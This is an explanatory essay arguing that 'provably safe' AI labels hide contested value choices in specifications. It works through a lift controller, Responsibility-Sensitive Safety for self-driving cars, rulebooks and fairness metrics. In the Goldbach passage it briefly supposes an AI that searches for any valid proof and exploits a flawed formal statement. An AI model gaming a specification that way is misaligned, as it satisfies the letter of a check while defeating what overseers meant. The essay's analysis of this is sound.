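# "Provably safe" labels and the legitimacy of the value choices behind them

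## What a claim of "provably safe" says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine meets a written requirement. Chip designers have used it routinely since about 2000, and the seL4 project produced an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer) along with proofs of its properties. Over the past decade, some AI researchers have proposed extending the method to AI, including future systems more capable than people. They have called the goal "provably beneficial", "provably safe" and "guaranteed safe" AI.

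A safety proof shows that a system meets its specification. Whoever wrote the specification decided which harms count, how much risk is tolerable and who bears the remaining risk. These are value choices, which reasonable people could make differently because they weigh harms, benefits or groups differently, and the proof does not show that they are right. The worry is that people who hear "provably safe" will assume the value choices were proved too, and will accept them and whoever made them without being given an argument for either. Some researchers expect the opposite, because a written specification gives critics something definite to challenge.

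### A lift that never moves with its doors open

The usual vocabulary comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper that builds a safety claim from a specification, a world model and a verifier. Its examples range from self-driving cars to machines that synthesise DNA, but a lift is a simpler example of how the parts work.

Suppose the engineers want certainty that the lift never moves with its doors open. The *specification*, P, states that requirement precisely enough for a computer to work with: in every state the lift passes through, the car is at rest or the doors are shut. The system, S, is the control program, and the *world model*, W, is a mathematical description of the surroundings it acts on. W might include the assumptions that a latched door is shut, that a resting car starts to move only if the motor has power, and that the brake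 stops the car within half a second of the program cutting the power and then holds it still.

The *verifier* is the procedure that checks S against P under W. For a lift this simple, an engineer could do the check on paper by finding a condition that holds at the start and that no action of the program can break. One such condition is "the car is at rest or the door is latched". It holds at power-up because the car is standing still. The program powers the motor only while the door is latched, so powering the motor preserves the condition. The program releases the latch only when the power has been off for half a second, and by then, under W, the car is at rest. Cutting the power and engaging the latch cannot break the condition either. The condition therefore always holds, and since a latched door is shut, P always holds too.

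For a real controller, software does this work and produces a *proof certificate*, a file that records the argument so that others can check it. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one takes little. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to a checker for mathematical proofs that is only 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people can trust the checker.

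Written out, the claim is that system S meets specification P relative to world model W. Let H(S, W) stand for all the histories, or sequences of states, that can occur when S runs in a world that behaves as W describes, and let P stand for the set of histories that the specification allows. The claim is then

H(S, W) ⊆ P,

and the name for this relation is *conformance*.

Shortening the claim to "the lift is safe" drops the world model W, and with it the conditions under which the result holds. If the brake pads wear until the car needs a full second to stop, the program can open the doors on a moving car, and the proof will still be correct. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then one should believe that the specification holds in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.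 Calling the lift "safe" leaves out both ε and n, although the bound depends on them. If each trip is a step and ε is one in 100,000, the bound falls to 37 per cent after 100,000 trips, about a year for a fairly busy lift. The actual probability may be higher, since a false assumption need not lead to an accident.

The label also leaves out P, the property that was proved. The proof covers one event, and not doors that close on a hand, cables that snap or cars that strand people between floors. A lift that never leaves the ground floor satisfies P. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), an issue of the programming newsletter Computer Things, points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every requirement of this type. Somebody also chose P. Before the proof began, they decided whether the car may creep the last few centimetres with its doors already opening, which saves everyone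 a second but puts a small risk on people who are unsteady on their feet.

Claims that don't involve proofs get abbreviated too. Dalrymple and colleagues answer critics of world models by saying that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the real world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, and an engineer who has the full statement loses nothing by using the short form, but the worry is about people who only ever see the short form.

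### Two meanings of "safety"

There is a second source of trouble in the word "safety" itself. In formal methods, the field to which formal verification belongs, a *safety property* is a requirement that some stated bad event never happens. Its counterpart, a *liveness property*, requires that some good event eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, work with an exact version of the idea. They treat a property as a set of infinite histories. A history that breaks a safety property must break it at some definite point, after which no continuation can repair matters. With σ for a history, σ[..i] for its beginning up to step i, and β for a continuation, P is a safety property when, for every σ,

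σ ∈ P if and only if, for every i, there is some β such that σ[..i]β ∈ P.

A history satisfies a safety property exactly when every beginning of it can still be continued acceptably. The requirement that the lift never move with its doors open is a safety property, because once the car has done so, nothing that follows can undo it. "If someone calls the lift, it eventually comes" is a liveness property, because however long the passenger has waited, the lift may still come. Alpern and Schneider care about the difference because it determines which sort of proof an engineer should look for. A safety proof shows, like the argument above, that every step preserves some condition, while a liveness proof shows that some quantity keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever.

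The "bad" event in this definition need not hurt anyone. One example in Computer Things is a clock that never runs backwards. "The lift never stops at the fourth floor" is also a safety property, even if the tenants there object to it. Proving a safety property therefore shows that a certain event cannot occur in the model, and the event counts as bad only because whoever wrote the property treated it as bad.

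People who study accidents use "safe" in a different sense. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the dominant definition in industry, under which a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. No universal standard fixes how much risk is acceptable, and Fearnley and Habli write that decisions about it "entail value judgements". Calling even a lift safe in this sense therefore requires making a value choice or adopting someone else's. They also argue that in discussions of AI the word has widened to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. Someone who hears that an AI system is "provably safe" may have any of these meanings in mind, while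 the proof may address none of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity in a footnote that cites the 1987 paper. They use "safety" in a broader sense than formal methods does, one common in AI, to mean "the most important specifications of correct behaviour". Someone still has to decide which specifications are the most important. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI addresses this by asking that the specification encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. But the definition does not require that deliberation, and a specification that three people drafted in an afternoon can carry as strong a guarantee as one that came out of a year of public hearings, because the strength of the guarantee depends on the verifier and the world model.

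### From "provably beneficial" to "guaranteed safe"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used a related label in a January 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*. His essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* sets out what he hoped to prove. The machine he describes has one goal, to satisfy human preferences, which it starts out uncertain about and learns from what people do. In some simple cases, one can prove that a person should expect to do better with such a machine available than without it, whatever their preferences, under what Russell calls "reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". Nobody has to write down a list of values, but the proof covers only one person and one machine, so it doesn't remove the problem of value choices. People's preferences conflict, and Russell leaves mediating among them to "social scientists as well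 as engineers".

The phrase "provably safe" was in use before it became the title of a manifesto. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's doubts about "provably safe" AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities). He objected to the world model, because a proof that rests on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

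The manifesto by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro has "provably safe" in its title, but the term they define in it is "provably compliant system", meaning a system that provably meets certain formal specifications. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so people should run only AI that carries a proof of its own compliance. They divide the work into finding the algorithm, creating the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. They expect machines to take over most of this but want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. They compare the scheme to drug approval and expect society to agree on the safety standards. They leave mostly open how society would agree, though they suggest that voting rules could govern changes to a specification.

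In 2024 Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with fourteen others, replacing "provably" with the looser word "guaranteed". Dalrymple and colleagues accept a formal proof as a guarantee, but also an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and even an estimate of such a bound that approaches the true value only as computing time grows. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with formal proof at 9 or above. They rank specifications separately, from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification encodes everything that humans might want in every context. One of their examples has a far more modest specification. It is a translator between programming languages, which must produce a program that does the same thing as the original and lacks certain kinds of security hole. That translator and a system with a comprehensive specification could both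 be called "guaranteed safe".

### Verification, validation and the right to choose

Engineers use the terms verification and validation to distinguish meeting a specification from having the right one. According to *Product Validation*, part of NASA's guidance on systems engineering, verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done". Engineers verify a product by checking it against every "shall" in the requirements. They validate it by putting it in its intended surroundings, with its real operators where possible, and comparing what happens with what customers and users expected. Products sometimes pass verification but fail validation. NASA warns that resolving this may involve redesign, negotiation and compromise with the people concerned, and that some projects end in cancellation.

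In *System Validation*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, Faisandier and Adcock describe verification as "based on truth" and validation as "based on value judgement", and note that people commonly confuse the two. They assign verification to the team that developed the system, and validation to experts and others from outside it. A formal proof is unusually thorough verification, but it contributes nothing to validation. A trial with real passengers might show that wheelchair users cannot get through the lift doors before they close, even though P was true throughout.

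Validation is also limited because it doesn't test whose expectations should count. Suppose the landlord commissioned the lift and wants it to skip the fourth floor. The lift can fully satisfy the landlord while the fourth-floor tenants use the stairs. Whether the landlord had any right to decide this for them is a question of legitimacy, a word that philosophers and social scientists use in two senses.

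The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010, revised 2023) separates a descriptive sense of legitimacy from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in the rulers or trust in the legality of their rule. In the normative sense, a regime is legitimate when its authority is justified. Here, "perceived legitimacy" means the belief, and "legitimacy" means the right to make a binding choice for others. Either can exist without the other, and the worry about "provably safe" is that a correct proof of conformance increases perceived legitimacy without increasing legitimacy.

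Philosophers have long disputed what would justify such a right. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. On that view a panel of good engineers might well be entitled to set the rules for a lift, since few passengers know much about brakes. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that laws need a democratic justification, so a follower of his would not accept the panel's skill as enough. Having the right to choose is also different from choosing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Philip Pettit's view that a state can impose a just order in an improper way, and so be illegitimate, while a legitimate state can fail to be just. Similarly, people with no right to set a specification could write an excellent one, and a fair vote could produce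 a poor one.

These theories are about states, and a company's specification for its own product is not a law. The difference narrows, though, if the more ambitious plans succeed. Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require that all sufficiently powerful hardware block code that lacks a proof of compliance. People would then be unable to disobey the specification, so it would constrain them more tightly than most laws, which rely on the threat of court action.

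## Where value choices enter a proved specification

The lift's specification was one sentence without numbers, and most of its value choices were in what it left out. A machine that moves at speed among the public needs numbers in its specification, and someone has to choose them. Driving is a well-documented example.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for automated cars. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, where Shashua was chief executive. They wanted an alternative to using mileage as evidence of safety. They estimated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show by driving alone that its cars kill someone less than once in a billion hours, and would have to start again after every software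 change. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as guaranteeing "collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem" for cars that follow the rules. In AI safety, the forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* recommends RSS as "remarkably close to what we want".

### The proof behind a following distance

The simplest rule concerns two cars in a single lane. The front car may brake hard without warning. The rear car takes a moment to react, and may even be gaining speed during that moment, before it brakes to a stop. The minimum gap between them is

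d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time,
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car must manage once it responds,
- b_max is the hardest braking by the front car that the rear car has to allow for.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

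When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the "proper response". It may accelerate by at most a for the response time, and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is much like the proof for the lift. If the gap starts out safe, it must fall below d before the cars can touch, and d is just large enough for a car that responds properly from that point to avoid a collision. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting anything, and the same argument applies when it drives on. So the rear car never hits the front car, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses.

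The argument goes through for any response time, any acceleration and any pair of braking figures in which b_min is the smaller. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later put the rule, and its counterpart for oncoming cars, through formal verification, again with symbols in place of particular figures. The theorem therefore stays true while the distance changes. Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a at 3 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s². Three settings of the other two numbers give these results:

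| Response time ρ | Rear car's braking b_min | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 | 1,200 |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 111 m | 3.7 | 930 |

The last column assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap. A company could truthfully call a car "provably safe" under any of the three settings, as long as the car reacts and brakes as its setting requires.

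### Who gains and who bears the risk

With a 42-metre gap between cars, a lane carries almost twice as much traffic as with an 83-metre gap, so nearly everyone on a busy road arrives sooner. But the guarantee then holds only if the automated car can brake at 6 m/s² whenever it has to. If hot brakes or worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s², then in the worst case it hits the car in front, which has already stopped, at about 65 km/h. With an 83-metre gap, it would have stopped just in time. The people in the front car share the extra risk, although they chose neither the automated car nor its settings. Anyone driving close behind the automated car also has to cope with its harder stops.

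The burden of a longer gap is spread more thinly, since thousands of drivers each lose a little time and the manufacturer has a car that customers may find timid. Response time is a little different because it depends partly on the equipment. A company with slow sensors has to declare a full second and accept a gap of 111 metres. But a regulator could also require everyone to allow a full second as a margin against faults, which would mean giving up road space for safety.

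b_max is the hardest braking the rule assumes from the car in front. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² when b_max is 8, a rear car that keeps the required 83-metre gap and responds properly can still hit it at about 34 km/h. Raising b_max to 10 would remove that risk and add 11 metres to the gap. Some cars might brake harder still, and allowing for a front car that stops instantly would require a gap of 139 metres. Researchers can measure how hard cars can brake, but how many of the hardest-braking cars the rule may leave uncovered is a value choice that measurement cannot settle.

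Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade soundness (how rarely reality breaks the assumptions) against usefulness (how freely the car can drive), and they argue that regulators should set them. They also lean towards usefulness. Their follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), discusses the Swedish parliament's 1997 policy of reducing road deaths and serious injuries to zero. One way to pursue it is to lower urban speed limits from 50 to 30 km/h. They object that journeys would take 66 per cent longer, and propose preventive braking that keeps traffic moving. Someone could prefer slower journeys to spare pedestrians without making any mathematical error.

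### Assumptions that the road can break

Critics have concentrated on the gap between the model's cars and real ones. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined RSS with funding from Intel, which then owned Mobileye. They point out that a car's software has no reliable figure for how well the car ahead can brake, since that car's owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and has only an estimate of its own car's braking ability. On a snowy road, the front car may stop on a cleared track while the one behind, slightly to the side, has its tyres on ice.

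They calculated that for two cars at 25 m/s, the minimum gap ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car brakes very well and the front car badly, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A gap of 727 metres would be absurdly long on a dry summer day, and 1.4 metres would be dangerous on ice, so they divide driving conditions into many small classes, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove safety separately within each. The car then has to estimate which class it is in.

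This repair is sensible and makes the proofs useful in more places. It also moves part of the value choice, because someone must now decide how sure the car has to be that the road is dry before it closes up to the shorter distance. The people in the car ahead have a stake in that decision.

In 2022 IEEE, the international association of engineers, published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846. Its working group describes the standard as a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which developers of safety models must take into account in certain scenarios. The standard leaves out errors of perception and prediction, and the group states that it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". A companion guide from 2024 covers how to choose values for the assumptions, given different performance targets. Agreeing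 on which assumptions developers must make still leaves open how cautious those assumptions should be, and a cyclist and a haulage company could disagree about what is "reasonably foreseeable".

### What the model counts as being to blame

RSS doesn't rule out every collision. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose instead to require that the car never be part of the cause of an accident. They define a road user as responsible for an accident if they failed to make the proper response. They prove that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules. If somebody else breaks the rules, a collision can happen, but the automated car is not responsible as long as it met its own obligations.

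The paper's treatment of pedestrians shows how much this definition settles. When a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light, a car with a green light may pass at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out when it is too late to stop. In a residential street, pedestrians have priority, so the car must always be able to stop short of anywhere that a person standing in the road could quickly reach. The paper puts the person's reach at 50 centimetres, assuming they take half a second to start slowing down and accelerate and brake at 2 m/s². If the person ran for a full second before starting to slow down, as a toddler might well do, the same calculation would give two metres.

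Children hidden behind parked cars are a harder case. RSS lets a car assume that nobody hidden from view will move out faster than some limit, and somebody has to choose that limit for each kind of street. Koopman and colleagues accept that some such assumption is unavoidable, since treating every parked car as hiding a child about to run out would bring traffic to a standstill. They suggest adjusting the speed to the circumstances, such as a ball rolling into the road. That still leaves open how much to slow down when there is no ball, and a commuter and a parent on the same street may disagree about that.

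Mobileye's critics suspected that RSS was a way to avoid liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that this was a misunderstanding, and the rules partly support him. If another driver does something dangerous, the automated car must get out of the way if it can do so without causing a separate accident, even if that means crossing a solid line. It may not avoid one crash by causing another that seems less severe. Shashua argued that judgements of severity are subjective and might miss something, such as a baby in the back of the other car. He added that Mobileye had chosen to leave this option out, and that society could add it. His reason has some merit, but the rule appears to forbid scraping an empty parked van to avoid a cyclist, even though many people would think that was the right thing to do.

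Koopman rejects blame as the main measure of safety. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder or more unexpectedly than people do, so human drivers keep running into the back of it. It is never at fault, but its crash rate is twice that of a human driver. He argues that its passengers would not think it safer. He was writing about how companies count crashes, but the point also applies to RSS, which allows a front car to brake as hard as b_max at any time, even without a reason.

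Koopman also sets out the case for judging cars by blame. It seems unfair to penalise a company for other people's mistakes, and there might be far fewer crashes if no car were ever at fault. He would track both total harm and blame, so that nobody could improve one figure by shifting crashes into the other. He and William Widen have also drawn up criteria for when an automated vehicle is safe enough, one of which is limiting the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people. A car could satisfy every RSS rule and fail that test, for instance by making motorways safer and residential streets more dangerous, because RSS doesn't take into account who is harmed.

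### Rules in order of rank

Many of the value choices in RSS are numbers, but a value choice can also be a ranking of rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Their starting point is that a car sometimes cannot obey all its rules at once, so its specification has to determine which rule gives way.

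A rule, in their scheme, is a function r that assigns to each possible outcome x a number r(x), which measures how badly x violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of rules together with a ranking. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

So x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. No gain on lower-ranked rules, however large, can make up for a loss on the top-ranked rule.

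Even a single rule requires a choice about how to measure violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues offer two measures. One counts how long the car exceeds the limit, and the other multiplies that time by the largest excess. A car that spends four seconds at 65 km/h violates the limit less than one that spends ten seconds at 50 km/h by the first measure (4 against 10), but more by the second (80 against 50). For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which treats a blow to a frail pedestrian as no worse than the same blow to a passenger in a seat belt.

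The ranking has a more visible effect. In one example, a car cannot stop before hitting an object in its lane, and an oncoming vehicle is in the other lane. If "avoid collisions that are your fault" ranks above "avoid collisions that are somebody else's fault", the car hits the object rather than swerving. Censi and colleagues say that this ranking captures the idea behind RSS. In their test of an unavoidable collision with slowly approaching traffic, the planner took one path when the two rules ranked equally and another when avoiding at-fault collisions ranked higher.

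In another example, an obstacle partly blocks the road. The car can squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line to leave more room. If the rulebook doesn't rank lane-keeping against clearance, developers can add either ranking. Censi and colleagues prove that such additions never reverse a preference the rulebook already contained. The theorem holds whichever ranking a company adds, and whether the obstacle is a skip or someone mending a bicycle.

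They write that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities, after which developers resolve any remaining ambiguities. The method specifies who could decide at each stage but includes no check that the public discussion took place.

### Formalisation errors and value disagreements

A specification can be wrong in two ways that need different remedies. In a *formalisation error*, people agree on what a requirement means, but the formal text fails to capture it. In a *value disagreement*, people differ over what the requirement should be, so the text has no agreed meaning to capture.

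RSS has examples of both. The RSS paper first considers a rule that whoever hits another car from behind is responsible. It then describes two cars climbing a hill slowly, where the front one loses speed and rolls back into the one behind. Common sense puts the responsibility on the front car, so the paper changes the definition. The first definition contained a formalisation error, and comparing the text with a judgement that everyone shares exposed it.

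Koopman and colleagues found a subtler error in the distance formula. Suppose a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s² is in front of a car that brakes at 8 m/s², both travelling at 30 m/s, with the other figures as before. The formula gives a negative number, so the minimum gap is set to zero and the car may drive with its bumper against the lorry. The formula compares only the vehicles' stopping positions, and the car, with its better brakes, would stop well behind the lorry. To get there, however, it would have to pass through the back of the lorry. The original proof misses this because it assumes that the front vehicle brakes harder. The gap actually needed is about 2.4 metres, and Koopman and colleagues supplied a formula that covers such cases, a correction people can accept whatever their values.

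Whether b_min should be 4 or 6 is a separate question. RSS is meant to formalise the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that what this duty requires is fluid and becomes clearer only gradually, through court cases about past accidents. At motorway speed, a gap of zero is plainly not reasonable care, and neither is the 139 metres that comes from treating every car ahead as stationary. For gaps between 42 and 83 metres, there may be no fact about what is "reasonable" that the formula could match.

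Shashua once challenged critics to find an accident in which RSS assigns blame differently from human common sense. Mobileye had checked 37 types of crash, covering 99.4 per cent of the six million crashes in a US government study, and had found none. This is good evidence against errors in how the rules about blame were formalised. The test cannot detect disagreement about values, because it assumes that people share the common sense it compares the rules with. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* calls "dangerous situations", "proper response" and "blame" subjective and open to interpretation, but the company's fact sheet, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, advertises a "universal definition" of safety for autonomous vehicles.

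### The contrast with mathematics

In mathematics, people can usually tell whether a formal statement is the right one. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It can be written in a line:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No one needs to read those lines to trust the result, but someone needs to know that the final line correctly states the hypothesis.

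The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported on it before the proof existed, so nobody could have altered it to suit the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Volunteers then put it in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran his own checks and explained why the formal theorems express the conjectures.

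A proof checker can compare one formal statement with another, but only people can judge whether a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis means what mathematicians have meant by it since 1859. They can judge this with confidence because mathematicians already agreed on what the hypothesis was.

Formalisation errors still happen, and an AI that searches for any valid proof is well placed to exploit them. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalised it in Lean but left out "greater than 2", an AI could immediately refute the formal statement, since 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would correctly accept the refutation, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain open.

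A milder mismatch appeared among the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a 1960 question in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The code proved what it stated, and readers could find the mismatch by comparing the code with the paper's title.

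Such a comparison ends the argument in mathematics, but it could not end one over the 42-metre and 83-metre settings, because both have correct proofs and no earlier text records which one people meant. The same goes for other numbers inside proved guarantees, such as the parameter epsilon, which sets how much a privacy-protected statistic may reveal about one person, or the threshold at which a system counts as fair in an audit.

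Both kinds of failure can also occur in one rule. Suppose a car's specification sets the same limit for hidden pedestrians on every street, so the car passes a row of parked vehicles outside a school at the end of the school day without slowing. Nearly everyone would call that a mistake, and an engineer could correct it as one. But somebody has to decide how much the car should slow on an ordinary street at noon, when there might be one child or none, before the engineer can put that into the specification.

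## The argument that the label lends unearned legitimacy

Suppose the town with that school licenses a fleet of automated taxis, and their maker advertises them as "provably safe". Few parents will learn how fast the specification lets a taxi pass the parked cars, or that somebody had to pick the speed. The worry about labels of this kind comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people who meet the label cannot or do not read the specification.
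2. They take conformance as evidence that the system is safe or fair.
3. So they, and officials and journalists, ask less about how anyone chose the specification.
4. The specification contains contested value choices that nobody properly authorised.

Conclusion: those value choices gain acceptance that they have not earned.

Acceptance here means perceived legitimacy. It is *unearned* when it comes from something other than a good reason to accept the choice or the chooser. The drop in questions described in premise 3 is *diverted scrutiny* when a label about conformance causes it. This can happen even when the proof is correct and the company is sincere, so the argument also covers cases without deliberate deception.

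The conclusion doesn't follow from premise 3 alone, because people who stop asking questions may simply have lost interest. It follows only if some of the unasked questions would have led to objections and other people take the silence for agreement. With a taxi licence, a council may well treat an empty public hearing as a sign that residents are content.

### Who reads the specification

The shortest rule in RSS is a formula with six quantities, and a reader has to work out that lowering one of them, b_min, from 6 to 4 m/s² doubles the gap between cars. Most passengers won't try, and a label is largely meant to spare them the trouble. The historian Theodore Porter draws a parallel with finance in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Shareholders in the United States receive audited accounts, but very few can read them, and experts know that many of the figures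 do not mean what they appear to mean.

People can reasonably leave much of this reading to others, however. Koopman and colleagues, for example, found and corrected the error in the RSS formula. If enough competent readers share the public's interests and can make themselves heard, premise 1 is true but harmless. This defence works better for formalisation errors than for value choices. An engineer who spots an error in a formula can expect everyone to want it fixed, but has no special insight into how much delay other people would accept to protect a child. Parents could answer that without reading any formula if someone told them there was a choice.

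Premise 1 is the easiest of the four to check. Researchers could count how many people open a published specification, ask passengers what they think the guarantee covers, and see whether local news outlets report experts' criticisms.

### What conformance is evidence of

Premise 2 doesn't by itself accuse anyone of a mistake. Conformance is evidence of safety, and the difficulty is how much weight to give it. Let c be the probability that the taxi conforms to its specification, and let q be the probability that a conforming taxi is safe enough by the listener's own standards, given everything that the specification and the world model leave out. Ignoring taxis that break their specification and turn out safe anyway, the listener should put the probability that the taxi is safe enough at

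c × q.

Suppose a parent starts with c at 0.7 and q at 0.6, and so is 42 per cent confident that the taxi is safe enough. A proof that raises c to 0.99 should raise that confidence to 59 per cent. A parent who hears "provably safe" and becomes 99 per cent sure is 40 percentage points too confident, because the proof contains no information about q. The advertisement might even be slight evidence for a lower q, since a company that wants to advertise a proof has a reason to pick a specification that is easy to meet.

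There are particular reasons to expect q to be low for fairness. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes several "traps" for researchers who try to build fairness into machine-learning systems. One, the *formalism trap*, is overlooking that fairness can depend on procedure and context, and can remain open to political dispute, in ways that no mathematical definition captures.

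Procedure matters because it is illegal to dismiss someone for their race but may be legal to dismiss the same person for another reason. The outcome is the same, so a specification that mentions only outcomes does not distinguish the two cases. American regulators also have an 80 per cent guideline for hiring tests. If 50 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women pass a test, the women's pass rate is 78 per cent of the men's, and the test falls short of the guideline. That is only the first step in a legal argument, because the employer can reply that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can answer that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. Software that provably keeps the ratio above 80 per cent meets the part of the law that is easiest to write as a formula.

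Context matters in choosing a definition of fairness. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that it was equally accurate for each group. Selbst and colleagues argue that mathematics cannot settle this conflict. They suggest that a court might care most about equalising false alarms, which keep people locked up. An employer screening CVs might worry more about wrongly rejecting candidates, since an interview will catch unsuitable candidates who get through. A company could truthfully advertise its system as "certified fair" under either definition.

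The guarantee may also cover too little of the process. A risk score might come with a proof that its thresholds keep racial disparity below some limit. If judges follow the score only some of the time, that limit still holds for the software but may not hold for the court's decisions.

Selbst and colleagues draw on law and sociology, and offer no data on how the public understands the word "fair" on a label. Their argument gives grounds for thinking that q can be low, but not that listeners believe it is high. Many people discount what sellers say about their own products, and "provably safe" in an advertisement might make them suspicious. Researchers could test this by showing people the same label with a demanding specification, a weak one or none. If people's ratings of the system stay the same, they are treating the label as evidence about q as well as c. Experimenters have begun to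 study how people respond to labels on AI.

### Why a procedure might quiet questions

Premise 3 needs a reason why a label about conformance would discourage questions about who chose the specification, and Porter's history suggests one. Porter argues that people insist on impersonal rules when they distrust one another's judgement. Tax codes, for example, are full of inflexible rules even though nobody has found a formula for the just tax bill. If the authorities merely asked for a fair share, people would dwell on their hardships, and if officials set each bill as they saw fit, taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. The rules reassure people by leaving less to anyone's discretion.

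In Porter's account, cost-benefit analysis gained its authority in the same way. A 1936 law allowed the US Army Corps of Engineers to build a flood-control project only if the Corps found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Critics have accused economists of using such calculations to take over decisions that belong to politics. Porter partly agrees, since agencies adopted the methods "to contain or bypass public debate". But he argues that economists could work so close to power only because people assumed they were following rules and adding nothing of their own.

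Porter's accountants make many unstated judgements while appearing to do routine sums. A program that checks proofs makes none, so its results should reassure people more. An official who looks for somebody whose bias might have affected the proof will find nobody, and may give up before reaching the person who wrote the specification. Porter was not writing about proofs, but the extrapolation seems reasonable.

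Specialists may stop asking too. Selbst and colleagues use the term *rhetorical closure*, from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, for cases in which the people involved declare a problem solved and move on. They worry that designers will assume a system is fair because it contains a mathematical model of fairness, but they do not measure how often this happens.

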